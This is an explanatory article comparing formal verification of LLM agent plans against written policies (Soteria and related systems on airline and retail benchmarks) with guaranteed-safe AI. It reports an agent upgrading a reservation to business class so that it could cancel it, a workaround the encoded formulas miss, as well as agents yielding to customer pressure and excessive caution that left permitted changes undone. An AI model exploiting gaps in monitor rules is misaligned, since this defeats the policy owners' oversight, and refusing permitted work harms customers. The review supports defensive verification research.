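# Checking AI agents' plans against formal norms, compared with guaranteed-safe AI

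## Two ways of proving that an AI agent will act acceptably

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and researchers are trying two ways of extending it to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions. Norm checking translates norms (laws, company policies, ethical rules) into logic and tests an agent's plan or proposed action against them. Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) tries to derive a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's effects from a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the model to check the system against that statement.

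Work on norm checking has dealt with refunds and retail returns, while GS AI is intended for systems that could cause catastrophes. But the goal of both is an argument that a machine can check, and in both cases that argument includes a premise about how the world behaves.

### An airline agent that handles cancellations

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software tools. The model reads a request and produces text. When the text is a tool call, which names a function and gives values for its arguments, a surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent by its language model, its tools, the external environment that the tools read and change, and a set of specifications for correct behaviour. It represents a run of the agent as a trace, a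 list of each call's tool, arguments and result. The paper's system, also called Soteria, checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out.

One of their test settings is an airline's customer service. The original version, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), includes a mock airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has a written policy to follow and thirteen tools, six of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer. He and colleagues use the later version of the benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the airline.

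Under the policy, the agent may cancel a reservation only if the passenger has flown none of its flights and the cancellation meets one of several conditions, such as a booking made within the last 24 hours or a business-class cabin. The cancellation tool does not check these requirements and cancels whatever reservation the agent names. The tools enforce some rules, such as returning an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile, but Yao and colleagues deliberately left others to the agent, as real companies do.

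Customers can also pressure the agent, as two examples in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) show. One customer gives an accidental booking as the reason for a request, which is not a valid ground, and then redescribes the accident as a "change of plans". Another keeps asking for an exception. With the policy in its instructions and no further safeguard, Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, still broke at least one formal specification in 9 of the 50 airline tasks that He and colleagues ran.

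A plan describes the steps an agent intends to take, including any branches, and is written before the first tool call. Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, and the agent drafts this plan: look up the reservation, compute the hours since booking, cancel if the answer is 24 or less, otherwise refuse. The plan omits the check for flown flights. If the passenger hasn't flown yet, it still produces the right final database, so a test that checks only results would miss the fault. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one. An agent can earn full marks for a return that it issued without the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires.

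### System, environment and property

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a paper they first circulated in 2016, describe verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system *S*, a model of its environment *E*, and a property to verify, here called *P*. The verifier answers yes or no to one question, whether *S* running in *E* satisfies *P*:

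S ∥ E ⊨ P

The parallel bars mean "running together with", and the double turnstile means "satisfies". If the answer is "no", the tool usually gives a counterexample, a possible run of the system that violates *P*. Some tools also give a proof if the answer is "yes".

In the airline case, *S* can be the draft plan and *P* the cancellation policy. *E* describes what the tools do. Soteria takes *E* from tool contracts, each of which states the condition that must hold before a tool is called (its precondition) and the condition the tool guarantees afterwards (its postcondition). One short counterexample to the draft plan is to look up RES123, find that the booking is 12 hours old, and cancel it. In GS AI, *S* is an AI system or one of its outputs, *E* is the world model and *P* is the safety specification. The same three letters therefore cover both programmes, and for any proof we can ask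 where its *E* came from.

When verifiers don't know *E* exactly, they have long used over-approximation, which means using a model that includes every behaviour the real environment can show, and possibly more. A model of the airline's database might let the flown-status tool return either answer and let the lookup return any cabin class. A plan that passes under this model conforms whatever the database contains. Seshia and colleagues say this works well for device drivers and similar software, where engineers know exactly how the system and its surroundings can interact. They doubt that it carries over to a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model loose enough to cover everything would produce too many spurious bug reports to be usable. Environment modelling is the first of their five challenges for verified AI;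 the others are writing specifications, modelling systems that learn, building fast enough verification engines, and designing systems to be correct from the start.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, express the same dependence as a conditional. A verification theorem for an agent states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified agent can therefore still go wrong because φ is false in the real world, or because ψ was the wrong requirement. At the airline, the flown-status tool might read a record that nobody has updated since the morning. The agent may then run the required check, receive the answer "not flown", and cancel a ticket that the passenger used an hour ago. The proof would still be valid, but φ would be false. If the policy's author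 forgot some class of passenger, ψ would be wrong, and the agent may follow every rule and still treat those passengers badly. Russell and colleagues add that no further proof can settle whether ψ is right, since nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with.

### Formulas for duties and for time

Writing *P* down requires a language. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what an agent must, may and must not do. Logicians usually take obligation as the basic notion and define the others from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains. Let *p* stand for "the agent cancels RES123", let ¬ mean "not", and read OB *p* as "it is obligatory that *p*". Permission (PE) and prohibition (IM, for "impermissible") are then

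PE p = ¬OB ¬p

IM p = OB ¬p

The agent may cancel if it has no duty to refrain, and must not if it does. OB *p* does not imply *p*, because agents can violate their obligations, which is why we check for violations. The most studied system, standard deontic logic, also has an axiom that rules out conflicting obligations (if OB *p*, then not OB ¬*p*). Philosophers dispute this axiom, and a rulebook written by several departments may well violate it.

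Temporal logic handles order. Its main operators are G ("always from now on"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). The formula G(request → F reply) is true of a run in which every request eventually gets a reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* gives a definition of "before" in terms of "until":

φ B ψ = ¬((¬φ) U ψ)

The formula means that φ does not stay false until ψ happens. If φ is "the agent checks flown status" and ψ is "the agent cancels", the formula rules out any cancellation without an earlier check. It is also true of runs in which the agent never cancels, as it should be, because a refusal needs no check.

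This version still has a hole. A check on somebody else's reservation would satisfy it, and so would a check that came back with the news that the passenger had already flown. He and colleagues close the hole by writing the norm in first-order logic, which can refer to individual calls and compare their contents. Slightly simplified, their formula is

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

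For every cancellation call *c*, there must be an earlier (≺) flown-status call *c′* that concerned the same reservation ID and returned "true", meaning that no flight has been flown. The duty is now expressed without the obligation operator, as a condition that a computer can check against a trace.

### Solvers, model checkers and theorem provers

Three families of tools do the evaluating. An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a formula about numbers, text strings or other data and searches for values that make it true. To prove that a plan obeys a norm, one asks the solver for a violation. Suppose the only ground for cancelling were the 24-hour rule, and the planner had written 48 hours by mistake. The query would be

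hours ≤ 48 ∧ hours > 24

and the solver would answer with a value such as 30, which is a counterexample. With the correct limit of 24 in the first half, no number fits both conditions. The solver reports "unsatisfiable", and that report amounts to a proof that this branch of the plan keeps to the 24-hour rule.

A model checker takes a system described as states and transitions and determines whether a temporal formula holds on every path the system can follow. If the formula fails on a path, the model checker returns that path. A theorem prover derives the property from axioms through rules of inference, sometimes with human guidance. It can treat infinitely many cases at once, where a simple model checker would have to enumerate them. The two methods overlap in practice. Soteria, for example, relies on Dafny, a program verifier that generates proof obligations from a program and tries to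 prove them automatically.

Two terms describe how far to trust such a tool. Write ⊢ φ for "the tool can prove φ" and ⊨ φ for "φ is true in every case the model allows". Then

sound: if ⊢ φ, then ⊨ φ

complete: if ⊨ φ, then ⊢ φ

An unsound verifier might approve a bad plan, while an incomplete one might fail to approve a good plan. The second failure wastes time and makes the agent less useful but does no direct harm, so people who build verifiers for safety give up completeness first. Often they have little choice, because no algorithm can decide every formula of first-order logic, and a solver may run out of time even on formulas it could decide in principle. To allow for this, He and colleagues use a runtime monitor that checks each call as the agent proposes it, whether or not the whole plan passed.

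Soundness holds relative to the model. He and colleagues state three assumptions under which their plan verification is sound: the contracts describe the tools faithfully, any judgement the plan delegates to a language model meets its stated condition when the agent runs, and the plan contains no loops. Their software can reject a plan with loops and test a language model's answer against the stated condition. It is harder to ensure in advance that the contracts are faithful. The monitor compares each tool's result with the postcondition and aborts on a mismatch, but by then the tool has already acted.

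### Where the two programmes come from

Norm checking comes from philosophy. Ernst Mally published an early symbolic logic of duty in 1926, and Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work made deontic logic a field of its own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Researchers in machine ethics later studied how a machine should apply moral and legal standards. Russell and colleagues included machine ethics in their research agenda, asking how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain material damage.

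Meanwhile, computer scientists studying societies of software agents were giving those agents explicit norms. Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, reduced deontic definitions of norms to temporal formulas and built them into a planner, so that the norms shaped the plans it produced. She tried the method on a traffic-law scenario. Agents of that generation worked from formal descriptions of their domain. Language models can draft a plan from an ordinary request, which removes much of the work of writing those descriptions, but the draft comes with no assurance of any kind.

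Researchers responded by combining the older tools with the new planners. In their review of this work, He and colleagues mention LLM+P, a 2023 system that uses a classical planner for the planning, and VeriPlan, a 2025 system that uses a model checker to check a language model's schedule against temporal formulas. AgentSpec, also from 2025, tests actions against rules during operation instead of checking a plan. Soteria checks both before and during the run.

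GS AI comes from the verification of hardware and software, and its roots also reach back to the work of logicians. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, traces how logical ideas of the 1950s had developed by 2003 into PSL, an industry-standard language for specifying properties. The mathematics of automata, abstract machines that read sequences of symbols, supplied the algorithms for model checking. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic, now the most widely used temporal logic in computer science, as a language for specifying programs. Software verification followed hardware verification, and by the mid-2010s Russell and colleagues could point to seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. They also saw that AI would be different, because the correctness of ordinary software is defined against a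 fixed and known model of a machine, whereas a robot's designer has only partial knowledge of the robot's surroundings.

Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Russell, Tegmark and Seshia, brought several such agendas together under one name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They begin their case for the programme by arguing that testing is weak, since testers can search for months and still miss a serious failure. They also say a safety specification might include rules of lawful driving, so a formalised norm can serve as *P* in a GS AI system, as it does in Soteria.

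The overlap raises the question of whether both programmes are limited mainly by the need for a world model, or whether norm checking faces a milder problem that engineers can solve one tool at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a world model one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, and that safety often concerns outcomes. A list of tool calls cannot show whether an agent has obeyed "Do not leave a passenger stranded overnight", because that rule concerns what happens to a person afterwards. Norm checkers might therefore avoid the hardest modelling by keeping to rules about conduct, such as "Check the flight status before cancelling", which concerns only calls and their order. Yet Soteria's proofs already depend on tool contracts, which are a small world model, and a norm such as "cancel only if no flight has been flown" depends on a fact that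 a database may have wrong.

A second question is whether objections to "provable safety" apply equally to both programmes. Some critics object that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Others point out that words such as "harm" have no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss both difficulties as problems for GS AI, where the specification may have to cover injury to any human being by any route. A norm checker may only have to handle an airline's cancellation policy, which is a few pages long, and a database with a fixed list of fields. An objection that is serious for GS AI may therefore have little force against a norm checker, so each objection needs testing against the two programmes separately.

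## How an agent's plan is checked against formal norms

Whether an objection to provable safety applies to a norm checker depends on how the checker turns a written policy into a verdict on a particular action. Soteria is a good example of these steps because it combines a proof about the whole plan with a check on every call. He et al. also published all the formulas they used, so we can see what Soteria's perfect compliance score means.

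### From the policy to formulas and contracts

The preparation happens once for each domain. A language model reads the policy document and the tool definitions, then drafts a contract for each tool and a set of first-order formulas over the trace of tool calls. People correct the draft by hand. They go through the policy clause by clause and make sure each rule has at least one formula if it concerns a state-changing action and a trace can show whether the agent obeyed it. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for an online shop and 41 for Toolathlon, a collection of office and programming tasks.

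Many of the formulas concern order, like the flown-status rule. In its full form, that rule requires an earlier lookup of the reservation and an earlier flown-status check on the flights in it. Other formulas restrict the arguments of a single call (at most three gift cards per booking) or require something to happen later (an agent that writes a file must then read it back). A further predicate, written ⇝, covers rules about where a value came from. He and colleagues illustrate it with a refund:

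∀c : Refund. ∃c′ : GetReservation. c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.rid = c.rid

The amount of every refund must depend on data from a lookup of the same reservation, which prevents the agent from inventing a figure.

Tool contracts are simpler, since each one concerns a single call and ignores the rest of the trace.

### The plan as a graph

When a request arrives, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language that He and colleagues designed for this purpose. The plan is a guarded transition system, which is a directed graph. Its nodes are states, meaning stages of the procedure, and its edges are transitions between them. Each transition carries at most one action, such as a tool call, and may have a guard, a yes-or-no condition on the data collected so far. The faulty cancellation plan for RES123 looks like this:

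| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | compute the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | none | Cancel if hours ≤ 24, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | cancel the reservation | Done |

"Done" is an accepting state, in which the agent has completed the task. "Not permitted" is a halting state, in which it cannot safely continue.

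Many requests involve standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans that it has already verified. Each sub-plan has its own contract, and a larger plan can invoke it as if it were a tool. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the model only has to connect two sub-plans, and the verifier uses their contracts instead of rechecking their inner steps.

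### What the verifier proves

The verifier works through the graph from the start. For each state *s* it builds a formula Σ(s), called the symbolic state, that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have when the agent gets there. A transition from *s* to *s′* with guard *g* contributes

Σ(s→s′) = δ(Σ(s) ∧ g)

where δ adds whatever the action establishes. For a tool call, this is the tool's postcondition. If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their contributions with "or". In the cancellation plan, Σ(Check rules) contains the postconditions of the lookup and of the hours calculation, and Σ(Cancel) also contains hours ≤ 24. Neither formula mentions the real age of RES123, since both cover every reservation that the contracts allow. This is how Soteria over-approximates the airline's database.

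The verifier then checks three properties. The first is that every tool call satisfies its tool's precondition *P*:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(arguments)

The second is progress, meaning that the plan cannot get stuck. Every state before the end must be reachable, so Σ(s) must have at least one solution, and the guards that lead out of a state must cover every case:

Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ)

The plan for RES123 passes this check because every number of hours is either at most 24 or above 24. If the planner had written "below 24" and "above 24", the plan could not continue for a booking exactly 24 hours old and would fail.

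Policy compliance, the third property, depends on what the agent did earlier as well as on the current values. The verifier therefore adds some bookkeeping that exists only in the proof, which He and colleagues call the ghost state. It contains a step counter, a log for each tool that a formula mentions, and a record of which tools' results contributed to each variable. Each log entry gives a call's step number, arguments and result. A formula about the trace can then become an assertion about the logs. In the simplified version that identifies flights by reservation ID, the flown-status rule becomes

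∀i. ∃j. flown[j].step < cancel[i].step ∧ flown[j].rid = cancel[i].rid ∧ flown[j].result = true

where *i* ranges over the cancellation log and *j* over the flown-status log. Soteria places this assertion at every end state and passes it to Dafny, which tries to prove it for all paths.

On the path to "Not permitted", the cancellation log is empty, so the assertion holds trivially. On the path to "Done", the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-status log has none, so the required *j* does not exist. Dafny reports an error, and Soteria sends the planner a diagnostic that names the violated formula.

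To repair the plan, the planner must add a flown-status call after the lookup and a guard that continues towards cancellation only when the call returns "true". Without the guard, if the tool's contract allows it to return "false", the symbolic state includes that case and the assertion, which requires "true", cannot be proved. The planner has eight retries in the main experiments. If some formulas remain unproved after that, Soteria goes ahead with the strongest partly verified plan and adds the unproved formulas to the agent's prompt as warnings.

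### Checking each call during the run

A proof about the plan does not make the agent follow it. By default, Soteria shows the agent the plan as a worklist, a flowchart that shrinks as results come in. When the hours calculation returns 26, for example, the branch leading to cancellation disappears. The agent can still call any tool, so it can look up RES456 if the customer asks about it halfway through.

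The runtime monitor checks the agent's calls in case it departs from the plan. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and evaluates the relevant formulas. Suppose the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. The trace contains no flown-status check, so the monitor blocks the call and returns an error message that names the missing step. The agent runs the check, gets "true", and tries again, and the monitor allows the cancellation. The monitor needs no solver because a recorded trace contains actual values, and the delay it adds is negligible compared with the time the language model takes.

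Blocking works less well for norms that require a later action. An agent breaks the rule about reading a file back only by finishing without doing so, and by then there is no call to block. For such norms, the verifier proves in advance that every path to the end of the plan includes the required step, and the monitor checks for outstanding obligations when the task ends. Soteria also has a strict mode for high-stakes work, which permits only the transitions in a fully verified plan. In that mode, the agent could not look up RES456 during the cancellation.

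After a call is blocked, the agent still has to help the customer. *The Verifier Tax*, a study of airline and retail tasks with two open-weight models, found that enforcement could intercept up to 94% of non-compliant actions but that this rarely led to a task completed safely. Soteria uses the worklist to help the agent recover from a block by showing it which steps remain and whether another branch is open. If no other branch is open, the agent falls back on its own reasoning, with the reason for the block in its prompt.

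### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced Toolathlon, which has 604 tools from 32 applications. The best model at the time completed 38.6% of its tasks. The 43 tasks used to test Soteria involve terminals, file systems and documents. Four language models attempted each task once.

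He and colleagues used four baselines. One put the policy in the agent's prompt. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, and Agent Behavioral Contracts checks preconditions and invariants during the run. The fourth, AgentSpec, uses rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might apply before any bank transfer, check whether the recipient is a relative, and ask the user to confirm if not. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) found that such rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and every traffic violation in their driving tests. He and colleagues translated their own formulas into AgentSpec's format for the comparison.

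Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent violated nothing, and success is the share that it also completed according to the benchmark's own scoring. Soteria reached 100% conformance with every model on every benchmark, while no baseline exceeded 93%. The table gives completion and success as percentages, and each baseline column shows the best of the four baselines on that measure. Soteria's completion and success rates are equal because it had no violations.

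| Benchmark | Model | Best baseline: completed | Best baseline: completed without violation | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
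| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

According to the paper's appendices, a run conforms if it satisfies the tool preconditions and every formula that the monitor enforces. If the monitor blocks every call that would break a formula, a score of 100% mainly confirms that the software works. An agent that did nothing would also score 100%. The researchers also say they corrected some wrongly encoded formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The score is therefore good evidence that Soteria enforces its formulas whichever model it runs on, but it is not evidence that the formulas capture the airline's policy.

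In one baseline run, a customer wanted to cancel a reservation, and the agent upgraded it to business class to make it eligible, then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, yet none of their 24 formulas forbids it. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, ran the flown-status check and then cancelled would conform to all of them.

The formulas can also make the baselines look worse than they are. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) does not list the flown-status tool among the same benchmark's airline tools, so He and colleagues seem to have added it. An agent that skipped this tool and worked out from the flight dates that nobody had flown yet would respect the purpose of the rule but still violate the formula. Another formula requires an agent that has looked up any reservation to check flown status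 before transferring the customer to a human, whatever the customer wanted.

Completion avoids this problem, because the benchmarks' designers wrote the scoring. On completion, Soteria beats every baseline in seven of the eight airline and retail comparisons and ties in the eighth. The largest gain is for Opus on retail, from 53.5% to 90.4%. Without Soteria, most of Opus's retail failures came from excessive caution. It would collect all the necessary information and then transfer the customer to a human. It made the expected database change in 57% of the tasks that required one, and with Soteria it did so in all of them. The benefit here comes from having a concrete plan to act on, and Opus might have gained much of it from a good plan without any proof.

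On Toolathlon the advantage disappears. The two Claude models complete fewer tasks with Soteria than without it, with Opus falling from 13 to 8. Soteria scores higher on success only because the unguarded Opus violated a formula in 8 of the 13 tasks it completed. Across the benchmark, the most common violations were writing a file without first looking at the workspace or without reading the file back afterwards. Both checks are sensible, but skipping them is much less serious than cancelling a ticket against the rules.

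The results from single attempts are also noisy. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a lower limit of three planning retries. Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8% (95% confidence interval 46.3% to 55.3%), and AgentSpec's averaged 48.0% (45.5% to 50.5%), so we can't be confident that Soteria completes more tasks than a simpler monitor with this model. Faults in the tasks may add further noise. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline version lists known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of its 50 tasks, and it is unclear how many remain in the later version that He and colleagues used.

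Soteria costs more on conversational tasks because it writes a new plan after each message from the customer. An airline task with Opus cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 when the agent had only the policy in its prompt. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### How much the proof contributes

He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. The figures are again percentages.

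| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 74 | 44 | 54 | 32 |
| With proof | 80 | 46 | 56 | 32 |
| With proof and sub-plans | 80 | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| With proof, sub-plans and monitor | 100 | 60 | 100 | 62 |

Checking the plan by proof raised conformance by six percentage points (three of 50 tasks) for one model and two points (one task) for the other. The monitor closed the rest of the gap.

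The effect was probably so small because the agent often departed from a plan that was itself correct. Dafny proves a theorem about the plan, but in worklist mode the agent doesn't have to follow that plan. Failed proofs do not explain the small effect. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria fully verified the plan in 65 of 68 planning turns when it had sub-plans, and in 38 of 60 when it didn't. But without the monitor, the same model violated a formula in a fifth of the tasks even when it had sub-plans.

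The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so we can't tell how much of the final improvement in success depends on planning. Perfect conformance doesn't require a plan, however. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already reached 100% on the original airline and retail tasks with Agent-C, which uses the SMT solver Z3 to check a tool call while the language model is still generating it. Agent-C can regenerate a single argument with open-weight models, but has to request the whole call again with closed models. It also reads facts directly from the tools' data, for example to check before a refund whether the proposed payment method matches the one on the order. In the same study, AgentSpec averaged about 82% conformance with open-weight models.

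The same question about who wrote the test applies to Agent-C's score. Kamath and colleagues added 34 adversarial tasks in which a user pursues a forbidden goal, such as cancelling somebody else's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 29% of the retail tasks without protection and in none with Agent-C. However, they count harm only when the agent both breaks the policy and reaches the goal, so an agent with 100% conformance automatically has a harm rate of zero.

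Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report a more independent measurement in *NOMOS*. Their system compiles a policy into simple rules and checks each call against them without a solver. They scored the agent's calls against a reference encoding of the policy instead of the compiled rules. The share of state-changing calls that violated the reference fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. Some violations remained, as expected when the scoring rules differ from the enforced rules. The airline agent also made fewer state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353.

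### Three other places to put the formal check

Some researchers use a solver or model checker at a different point. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) checks single tool calls with Z3. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate a whole plan into input for a model checker. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network on a model checker's verdicts and then uses the network in place of the checker.

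| Work | What it checks | Against what | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, before the run | every path of a plan | policy formulas, with tool contracts as the model | the plan conforms if the contracts are true |
| He and colleagues, during the run | each proposed call | the same formulas, on the recorded trace | the call breaks no formula |
| Winston and colleagues | each proposed call | policy constraints, with facts that a language model extracts | no constraint rules the call out |
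| Ramani and colleagues | a whole plan | a goal, in a model that a language model writes | the modelled plan reaches the goal |
| Yang and colleagues | a whole plan | a boundary learned from a model checker's verdicts | the model checker would probably agree |

**Constraints on single calls.** In the Z3 system, the agent proposes a call and a second language model reads the conversation to fill in the variables that the policy mentions, such as the customer's membership tier. Call the policy Π, the extracted facts *F* and the statement that the call is permitted *p*. The system allows the call if

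Π ∧ F ∧ p

has a solution. If it has none, the system blocks the call and shows the agent which constraints conflict. This test is weaker than a search for violations. A solution shows only that permission is consistent with the policy and the facts, whereas to prove that the policy permits the call, the solver would have to find that Π ∧ F ∧ ¬p has no solution.

For example, in an early encoding of the airline policy, a booking made within the previous 24 hours implied permission to cancel, but nothing forbade cancellation otherwise. For a booking 30 hours old, nothing contradicts *p*, so Z3 finds a solution and the cancellation goes ahead. Winston and colleagues found such gaps by running the benchmark and tightened the constraints by hand.

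With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the checker reduced invalid calls from about half of all database-changing calls to 29%. Winston and colleagues counted valid calls by comparing them with the calls the benchmark expects, so this figure reflects mistakes in both the encoding and the extracted facts. It isn't comparable with Soteria's zero violations. With the checker, the agent also made fewer correct changes, and its overall success rate was only slightly higher. But it became more consistent. The rate at which it succeeded in all *k* attempts at a task fell by 26% as *k* rose from one to four, compared with 40% without the checker.

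**Plans as Kripke structures.** A Kripke structure is a common way to describe a system to a model checker. It consists of a set of states, the initial states among them, the permitted transitions, and labels that list the basic facts true in each state. Ramani and colleagues gave GPT-5 a planning problem and a proposed plan in English. GPT-5 wrote the Kripke structure and a temporal formula, F(goal), which requires the plan to reach its goal eventually. The model checker NuSMV then searched for a counterexample of some length *k*, that is, a solution to

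Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬φ(s₀, …, sₖ)

A solution is a run that begins in an initial state, follows permitted transitions and violates the formula φ.

On a simplified version of the PlanBench planning benchmark, this method reached an F1 score of 96.3% with GPT-5. (F1 combines precision, the share of approved plans that were valid, with recall, the share of valid plans that were approved.) The score excludes the 6.9% of cases in which errors in GPT-5's output prevented a verdict. When Ramani and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid, it scored 99.65% and took a third of the time. The method lowered the older GPT-4o's score much more, from 80% to 51%.

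Translation thus made the verdicts less accurate, even though NuSMV's checking is exact. The language model wrote the system, the environment and the property, and a mistake in any of them could change the result. Some of GPT-5's structures passed the check without fully matching the original plan. The study also tested only whether plans reach their goals. To test norms, one would have to replace F(goal) with a formula for a rule such as "no cancellation before a flown-status check", and also translate that rule reliably.

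**A network trained on a model checker's verdicts.** Yang and colleagues check robot plans written as short programs. A language model takes a plan and a rule in English, such as "Yield to pedestrians", and outputs a verdict on whether the plan follows the rule, with a written reason. For training, the model checker NuSMV checks the same plan against a hand-written temporal formula. A small network then learns to map the plan and the reason to a point in a ten-dimensional space, separating cases where the two verdicts agree from cases where they disagree. The training set contained 400 plans and 15 rules.

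RepV judges a new plan without running the model checker. If the plan's point falls on the "agree" side of the boundary, RepV keeps the language model's verdict. Otherwise, it reverses the verdict. In one example, the language model wrongly judged that a plan broke the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". RepV reversed the verdict with a stated probability of 97.1%, and NuSMV later confirmed that the plan complied. RepV's accuracy was at least 95% for simulated driving and a wheeled robot, and at least 90% for a legged robot and a drone, neither of which was in the training data.

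The stated probability comes from a separate calibration set of 400 cases. RepV measures the distance *d* from the new point to the nearest cluster centre and estimates how many calibration cases within that distance belong to the cluster:

probability = 1 − (1 − F(d)) · q / r

Here *q* is the share of all calibration cases that belong to the other cluster, F(d) is the fraction of those cases that are farther away than *d*, and *r* is the share of all cases within *d*. If *q* is 20%, F(d) is 95% and *r* is 50%, the result is 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 98%.

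RepV replaces the model checker's guarantee with an estimate of how often its verdict would match NuSMV's. Yang and colleagues define a plan as "safe" when the language model and the model checker agree about it, so a plan that breaks its rule counts as safe if the language model also classified it as a violation. Any error in the model that NuSMV used carries over to RepV's verdicts. The estimate also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set, which is doubtful for a new kind of robot, although Yang and colleagues found that the points for the legged robot and the drone were distributed in much the same way. The formula averages over all cases within *d*, so if accuracy declines with distance, it will be too optimistic for a plan at the edge of that range. Even if every assumption holds, an operator who accepts verdicts at 97.1% should expect about three errors in every hundred,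 and RepV gives no counterexample to help find them.

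## How guaranteed-safe AI is meant to work

RepV's 97.1% is an estimate of how often its verdict would agree with a model checker's. GS AI aims for an upper bound on the probability that an AI system will have unacceptable effects on the world. To calculate that bound, researchers have to describe the effects of actions as well as the actions themselves. Soteria's tool contracts describe only effects on the airline's database, while a GS AI system would also need to model effects on the passenger.

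### The definition

Dalrymple and colleagues set three criteria that a guaranteed-safe AI system must meet, one for each of its components:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
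- The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it over-approximates them.

How much of the world has to be modelled depends on the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask for a complete model. A fairly simple model may be enough if the specification is that a DNA synthesiser must not produce certain pathogens, but the model has to be far larger if the specification is that an AI system must never harm a human being. Designers can make the modelling easier by choosing a narrower specification, but they then guarantee less.

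The guarantee can be a formal proof that the system meets the specification for every input, or a bound showing that the probability of a violation is low enough. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of such a bound, provided that the estimate converges with more computation.

An appendix to their paper gives the definition in mathematical form. A policy π takes everything the AI system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action. A world model is a function

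m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where *S* is the set of world states, *A* the set of actions and *O* the set of observations. Δ stands for "probability distributions over" and P for "sets of". For each state and action, the model returns a set of distributions over what the system will observe next and what state the world will be in. A single distribution can express uncertainty with known odds. A set of distributions can also express Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody knows the odds.

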